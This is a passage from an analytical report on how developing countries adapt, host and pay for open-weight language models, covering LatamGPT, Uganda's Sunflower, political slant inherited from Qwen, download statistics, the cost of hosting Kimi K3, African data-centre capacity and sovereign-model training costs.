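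LatamGPT correctly answered 39.5 percent of nearly 105,000 questions about Latin American food, places and people, and Meta's version answered 37.6 percent. The newer Gemma 4 31B, which is less than half their size, scored 31.3 percent. But on a set of 500 questions reviewed by people, Gemma beat LatamGPT by 67 to 54. Araujo ran most tests only once and used an AI judge to mark the regional questions.

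A two-point gain is small for 297 billion tokens. In a second post, *Local Knowledge at a Price*, Araujo argues that an adapted model is limited by its base model, and that the regional data will stay useful long after newer models have overtaken LatamGPT. Developers can use such data to tune any model, or let a model look up facts in it. Araujo seems right about the model, but the project also gave engineers in the region experience of large-scale training, which they would not have got from compiling data alone.

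### Data, skills and the missing training text

The projects needed very different amounts of text and computing. A chip-hour here is one H200 chip running for one hour.

| Model | Base | Text added | Chip-hours of continued pre-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunflower 32B | Qwen 3 | 0.75 billion characters | about 64 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 30B | Nemotron 3 Nano | 150 billion tokens | about 3,700 |
| SEA-LION v4.8 120B | Nemotron 3 Super | 33.5 billion tokens | about 6,000 |
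| LatamGPT 70B | Llama 3.1 | 297 billion tokens | at least 18,000 |

The LatamGPT figure comes from Florez's estimate of six days on 128 chips. It assumes the chips ran near their theoretical peak, so the real total must have been higher.

Critics who say that a downloaded model is of little use without local data are right about Uganda. Qwen 3 was almost useless in most of the languages until Sunbird added text that only people nearby could easily have found. But a small organisation was able to gather enough of it. The paper has 14 authors, and Sunbird's Hugging Face page lists 12 team members.

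The objection about skills is stronger. Sunbird had already compiled 25,000 sentences in five Ugandan languages before it built Sunflower, the kind of earlier work that absorptive capacity depends on. It could also call on translators from Makerere University. Akera and colleagues argue that any country could follow their steps, but a country without a group like Sunbird would have to build one first.

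All three projects also lacked the full text their base model had learned from, which no local effort could supply. The usual way to prevent forgetting is replay, which means mixing some of the original training text in with the new. Even 1 percent can be enough, according to research cited in *Teaching LLMs Brazilian Healthcare* (2026). Meta has not published Llama's training text, so CENIA could only look for a substitute. Florez's slides show trials that mixed in science and mathematics material. Nvidia has published Nemotron's post-training data, and *Jupiter-N Technical Report* (2026) describes replaying part of it directly while adapting the same 120-billion-parameter model that AI Singapore used.

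Some of this forgetting may be avoidable. In *A Deafening Silence*, Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of it to the output parameters for tokens that rarely appear in the new text. They reduced it without any original data by changing one setting of the training algorithm. Their models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, so the method may not work as well on a model 50 times larger.

Without a base model's training text, developers also can't check whether it included their test questions, or find out what it contained about their country and who wrote it.

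### Political content in the weights

The last of these matters most with Chinese models. China requires AI services offered to its public to uphold "core socialist values", and developers train their models accordingly, so the weights that foreigners download reflect some of the government's positions.

The China Media Project asked Sunflower several political questions in Luganda, three times each. The answers on Taiwan's history were balanced, but others described China as a democracy with Chinese characteristics, avoided criticism of its human rights record and denied that Xi Jinping is a dictator. Answers about Chinese business in Uganda were mostly positive. The test was small and covered one language, and the published account does not compare Sunflower's answers about China with Qwen's answers to the same questions.

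The two models did differ on one Ugandan subject, the high salaries of members of parliament. Qwen readily mentioned that the salaries are controversial, while Sunflower attributed them to hard work and the need to attract talent. Retraining apparently made the model less critical, intentionally or not. The China Media Project worries that governments could use such models to control what people learn in languages that large companies neglect.

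Developers can remove much of this material by retraining a model. In early 2025 Perplexity, an American search company, retrained DeepSeek's R1 on about 40,000 prompts covering subjects that China censors. It reported that the new version answered freely and reasoned about as well as the original. Later that year, Rager and colleagues reported in *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models* that a compressed copy of a Perplexity model still gave refusals in line with Beijing's position. Users with limited hardware often rely on compressed copies, so they would need to test the copy they run.

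Sunbird mainly tried to improve translation, and there is no sign that it tried to remove Qwen's political slant. The slant matters a great deal in a tool that schoolchildren use to ask about history, though it does little harm in one that translates farming advice.

### What adoption figures can show

Many developers build on Qwen. In an August 2026 report quoted by Constellation Research, Hugging Face counted 151,448 models on its site derived from Qwen and 82,506 derived from Google's models. Alibaba claims more than 300,000 for Qwen, according to Fortune (2026), but that may include models on other sites. Few of these derivatives are likely to be as substantial as Sunflower. The third-largest source in Hugging Face's count, for example, is Unsloth, an account that publishes compressed copies of models and versions prepared for fine-tuning.

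Qwen's lead in downloads is larger still. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) reports that Hugging Face recorded about 2.05 billion downloads for Qwen in 2026, 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. In *The ATOM Report*, Lambert and Brand (2026) combined downloads, derivatives and other measures for about 1,500 leading models. They found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead.

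Download totals count requests for files, many of them made by machines, so they don't show how many people use a model, where they are or what they do with it. A company's servers may fetch the same model every time they restart, while a university that downloads it once can serve thousands of students. Models with fewer than one billion parameters account for 83 percent of all downloads to date, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), and developers use many models of that size inside search engines and other software, not as assistants. Sunflower 14B had about 3,700 recent downloads in mid-2026, which could have come from a few busy test servers or from offices all over Uganda.

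Scientific papers give better evidence, because researchers usually name the models they used. In *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?*, Dunivin (2026) searched 21 million articles and used trained classifiers to separate models that researchers had used from those they only mentioned. This left 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026. Dunivin focused on papers that used a single family of models, because these best show researchers' preferences. In 2026, open-weight families appeared in 44 percent of these papers, and Qwen alone in 22 percent. The share using OpenAI's GPT models fell from 81 percent in 2023 to 44 percent in 2026.

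Much of the growth came from China. After adjusting for differences between the papers, Dunivin estimated that 37 percent of those with a Chinese institution used a Chinese open-weight model in 2026. For papers with no visible link to China, the figure was 9 percent, and those papers used other open-weight models twice as often. Qwen's worldwide totals are therefore weak evidence that researchers in developing countries outside China have adopted it.

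Dunivin mainly compares papers with and without a link to China, which does not show whether poorer countries use open models more than richer ones. Dunivin also counts model families without distinguishing how researchers accessed them. A team in Kampala that paid to use Qwen over the internet would count the same as one that ran it on a university server.

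## Running open models with scarce computing power

A computer has to keep a model's weights in fast memory while it runs the model, so the size of the weights sets the minimum memory the hardware needs. Their size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bits per parameter, divided by eight.

Developers often compress each parameter to 4 bits. At that size, a model with two trillion parameters takes up about 1 terabyte. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory, so the model needs at least 13 of them, not counting working memory for the text it processes. A model with eight billion parameters needs about 4 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary laptop.

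### The cost of hosting Kimi K3

Most of the largest open models are "mixtures of experts", which use only part of their weights for each token. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, according to its published description, has 896 groups of weights, called experts, and selects 16 of them for each token. Only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion weights, about 4 percent, are active at once. This saves a great deal of computation but no memory, because each token may need different experts, and fetching them from a disk each time would make the model very slow.

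K3 should take up 1.4 terabytes by the formula, but its files total 1.56 terabytes, partly because the 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for every 32 parameters. Spheron, a chip-rental company, warns that the extra 160 gigabytes stop K3 from loading on a machine with eight of Nvidia's B200 chips.

SGLang's *Kimi K3*, a guide from the makers of a popular program for running models, gives the number of chips needed to run one copy of the model. The table combines its figures for three Nvidia chips with rental prices from autumn 2026. The B200 and B300 prices come from EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026), and the H100 price comes from EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

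| Chip | Chips for one copy of K3 | Rent per chip-hour | Rent per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 32 | $2.74 | about $770,000 |
| B200 | 16 | $9.52 | about $1.33 million |
| B300 | 8 | $10.85 | about $760,000 |

The cheapest way to host K3 all year therefore costs about $760,000, not counting engineers or a spare machine. Most governments could afford that, but few universities or startups in poor countries could.

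One copy also serves fewer people than the price might suggest. A user on Hugging Face ran K3 on 16 of Nvidia's H200 chips and got 17 tokens a second with one request, or a total of 147 with 54 simultaneous requests. At the higher rate, the machines could produce about 25,000 answers a day, each 512 tokens long. The total speed was still rising at 54 requests, and B300 chips would be faster. The first serving program the user tried had a bug that left too little memory, and the second, SGLang, worked only after the user fixed two settings.

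The chips also have to be close together. Lambda, a cloud company, runs one copy of the model across 16 chips in a single cluster with very fast links between the machines. A country with a few chips at each of several universities can't simply pool them to run it.

### Chips in Africa

Cassava Technologies, which builds data centres and fibre networks across Africa, recently opened a facility with 2,000 AI chips in Cape Town. That is enough to run 250 copies of K3 if the chips are B300s and about 60 if they are H100s. One facility could therefore run a copy for each of the African Union's 55 members, though with H100s it would have very little capacity left for research, business or training new models.

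Tredger's *Infrastructure fundamental for Africa to realise AI ambitions* (2026) quotes Boyd Chislett of Cassava's South African company, who said the facility is "not enough". Chislett estimated that 40,000 chips, a small number by American standards, would need more than 100 megawatts. Africa's data centres had a total capacity of about 300 megawatts in 2024, under 1 percent of the world total, according to Newzroom dot Africa's *Fastest cloud AI chips and zones are outside Africa* (2026).

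Amazon and Microsoft run data centres in South Africa, but Newzroom dot Africa found that the large cloud companies keep their biggest groups of AI chips elsewhere. Google lists no African location for its own AI chips. Businesses that need the fastest hardware have to send their data abroad, which adds delay, transit fees and legal work. About 40 percent of the continent's data centres are in South Africa, Nigeria and Kenya. A ministry in Malawi that rented Cassava's chips in Cape Town would still host its model abroad.

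Tshilidzi Marwala, the rector of the United Nations University, argues in a foreword to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues, 2026) that an open licence does not make an AI system accessible if the data, computing infrastructure and expertise needed to run it are concentrated elsewhere. The report recommends a public strategy for access to computing power, covering both fine-tuning and inference.

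### Small models, falling prices and hosted access

Many users don't need K3. At 4 bits per parameter, the larger version of Uganda's Sunflower takes about 16 gigabytes and Alibaba's new Qwen4-35B-A3B about 18, so either fits on a single AI chip or a well-equipped desktop computer. The owner can run the model without an internet connection. This gives a country real control, but over a weaker model than K3. Even a 4-gigabyte model needs a device to run on, and at the conference that Tredger covered, the head of the African Peer Review Mechanism said 57 percent of African schools have no computers.

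Falling prices mainly help people who want to use AI. Gomes described a steep fall in the cost of running a model of a fixed ability, but the best open models have grown in the meantime. Moonshot's grew from one trillion parameters to 2.8 trillion, so its latest model takes more hardware to host.

Chip rents have not fallen steadily either. *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference*, by the chip-price tracker Ornn, reports that the short-term rent of Nvidia's A100, a design more than six years old, rose 20 percent between March and September 2026. By late November, sellers had unsold servers and rents were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. A government planning to host its own model can't assume that rents will keep rising or keep falling.

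Older chips may matter more to such a government than falling prices. Ornn estimates that, at ordinary levels of use, running gpt-oss-120b, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI, costs $0.29 per million output tokens on an A100 and $0.64 on an H100. The two figures come from different test set-ups, so the A100's advantage is uncertain, but the chip clearly remains useful for models of this kind.

Hosted access means paying another company to run the open model. Ornn found that at several levels of ability, the cheapest suitable open model completed a task for about a fifth of the cost of a comparable closed model. At some levels a closed model was cheaper, and the best models were closed.

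Hosts can charge little because requests from many customers keep their chips busy. According to Ornn, a token costs two to three times as much at ordinary levels of use as at full use, and a ministry whose servers sit idle at night would pay for those hours too. Scale also helps. In a test mentioned by SGLang, K3 ran on 64 newer chips and reached about 3,000 tokens a second per chip, while the Hugging Face user got about nine. The tests differed too much for an exact comparison, but a small host is plainly at a large disadvantage.

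Sadki (2026), who runs a foundation in Geneva that trains health workers, thinks most developing countries cannot realistically own the hardware. *You cannot download a data centre* defines sovereignty over AI as the ability to choose, to leave and to judge, which is a useful way to decide how much control these countries still have.

Hosted open models do fairly well on the first two. Around 20 companies offer each of several popular open models through the marketplace OpenRouter, so a customer can switch hosts and keep the same model, which is rarely possible with a closed one. Judging whether a model works for a country's own clinics depends more on local experts than on computing power.

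When a country uses a hosted model, its data goes to someone else's servers, and the host's government can intervene. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that the Trump administration was considering an order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Such an order could cut off a ministry in Lusaka that relied on an American host, but it would not affect a copy on the ministry's own machines. Hosted access is therefore cheap and gives a country some freedom to switch, but it lacks the security of independent hosting.

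### Training a national model in Brazil or Mexico

None of these options enables a country to build its own model. *The Feasibility of Training Sovereign Language Models in the Global South* (Malagon, Ulloa Ruiz and colleagues, 2025) estimates what that would cost in Brazil and Mexico. The aim was to build a model good enough for education, legal reasoning and public administration, rather than to match the leading models. The estimate is based on DeepSeek-V3, which took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train.

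They compared training runs of 90 and 150 days, on new H100s at $33,000 each or older A100s at $12,000. They added 30 percent for other equipment and assumed the chips would run at 55 percent of their theoretical peak. Dividing the total operations by what one chip could do in that time gives about 350 H100s for the 90-day run and 210 for the 150-day run.

Malagon and colleagues estimated the total cost at $8 million to $14 million with H100s, and $19 million to $33 million with A100s. Electricity never cost more than $360,000. Every version stayed below their ceiling of $52 million, which they based on the first-year investment in a Mexican programme to extend internet access. Every version also used far fewer than 50,000 chips, the export-control limit they took from the abandoned US diffusion rule. They concluded that both countries could afford to train such a model, and that governments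 short of chips could compensate by training for longer.

These costs look too low. The study lists a 16 percent import duty on chips for Brazil, yet its results show almost the same hardware cost for both countries. Its assumption about chip speed matters more. DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, on a version of the H100 sold in China that calculates just as fast. The study's 350 chips would provide only about 750,000 chip-hours in 90 days.

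With DeepSeek's real figure and the study's prices, the 90-day run would need about 1,300 chips and cost $55 million, just over the ceiling. The 150-day run would need about 775 chips and cost $33 million, or $39 million with Brazil's duty. The slower run would still be affordable, so the argument for training longer still holds after the correction.

The estimate covers only hardware and electricity, not salaries, data or the experiments that precede a successful run. Brazil and Mexico are also much richer than Uganda or Cambodia. The trained model would be about as good as one that has been available to download since December 2024. Even the study's lowest figure, $8.4 million, would cover 11 years of rent on the chips for K3. A government that trains its own model is therefore paying mainly for experience and for training data it can inspect.

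### Malaysia's one-day announcement

In May 2025 Malaysia announced a national AI system that would run a DeepSeek model on Huawei chips, and presented it as sovereign AI. It withdrew the announcement within a day under American pressure, according to Sharma. Days earlier, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's advanced AI chips could violate American export controls.

The pressure could not cut off Malaysia's access to the model, because DeepSeek had already published its weights. Any Malaysian ministry could still download them and run them on another company's chips. Access to chips was more vulnerable, since only a few companies make them and those companies' governments watch where they go. Using Huawei's chips would have shifted some of Malaysia's dependence from Nvidia and Washington to Huawei and Beijing. Because Malaysia backed out before it was committed to anything,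 the episode can't show how hard it would have been to leave Huawei later.

### Sharma's comparison with telecoms

Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, sees Malaysia's plan as part of a wider Chinese strategy. In Sharma's view, Chinese companies give away model weights to create demand for the chips, cloud services and training needed to use them, much as Chinese lenders once financed telephone networks to sell Chinese equipment.

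The main example is Ethiopia. In 2006 the state-controlled equipment maker ZTE offered it $1.5 billion in Chinese state credit to build a national network, without demanding that it open its economy. Mobile subscriptions grew more than tenfold in five years. But Ethiopia had awarded large contracts without competition, and this cost it much of its bargaining power. To regain some, it eventually split the next contract between ZTE and Huawei. Removing such equipment is expensive even for a rich country. The approved costs of replacing Chinese equipment in rural American networks reached $4.98 billion, and the work is unfinished after six years.

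Sharma finds that some of the same companies sell AI in the same way. Huawei opened a cloud region in Egypt and launched an Arabic language model alongside it. It has also promised to train 150,000 people in sub-Saharan Africa and 300,000 in Pakistan. In August 2025 DeepSeek released a model in a number format that it said was designed for the next generation of Chinese chips. Eight Chinese chipmakers had DeepSeek's latest model running on their hardware the day it was released in 2026.

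The evidence from K3 is more mixed. The SGLang guide has instructions for chips from Nvidia, AMD and Huawei, so buyers do not have to choose Chinese hardware. The set-up for Huawei's A3 series takes 32 cards, compared with eight of Nvidia's B300s, and the model cannot yet call other software on it. When it was written, the guide listed only two set-ups as fully verified, both on the B300. For now, K3, one of China's best open models, probably gives buyers more reason to choose Nvidia than Huawei.

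American companies also profit from the hardware and cloud services used with free weights. Ornn cites Nvidia's acquisition of Hugging Face on 3 September 2026, which links the main site for downloading open models with the largest seller of chips to run them. Sharma acknowledges that Nvidia makes its own "sovereign AI" deals and that African projects rely heavily on American clouds and grants. The claim that free weights help sell these products and services is convincing, but a buyer can get them from either country.

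Sharma argues that the deeper dependence is on the next release. A country can keep the model it has, but that model becomes outdated, and the country must go back to the supplier for a better one. Beijing could then use its planned export controls to decide which countries get it.

Open weights can reduce dependence on a supplier because they can be copied, kept and replaced, and Sharma accepts much of this argument. Once a country has the file, its supplier can't take it back. Sharma calls today's dependence "shallow" because a ministry could retrain on an American model within months, but warns that this will change if custom models, tools and trained engineers build up around Chinese models faster than users can move. Sunbird's move towards Gemma after it built Sunflower on Qwen suggests that this has not happened in Uganda. Sunbird's retraining needs so little computing power that starting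 again on another base model is far easier than replacing a telephone network. Ethiopia needed years to bring in a second supplier for its network, while anyone building on open models already has several.

If developers stopped releasing good new open models, the harm to a country would depend on what it uses them for. A health service that translates leaflets could use an old model for years with little harm, but a government that needs AI to defend its networks would face attackers using newer models.
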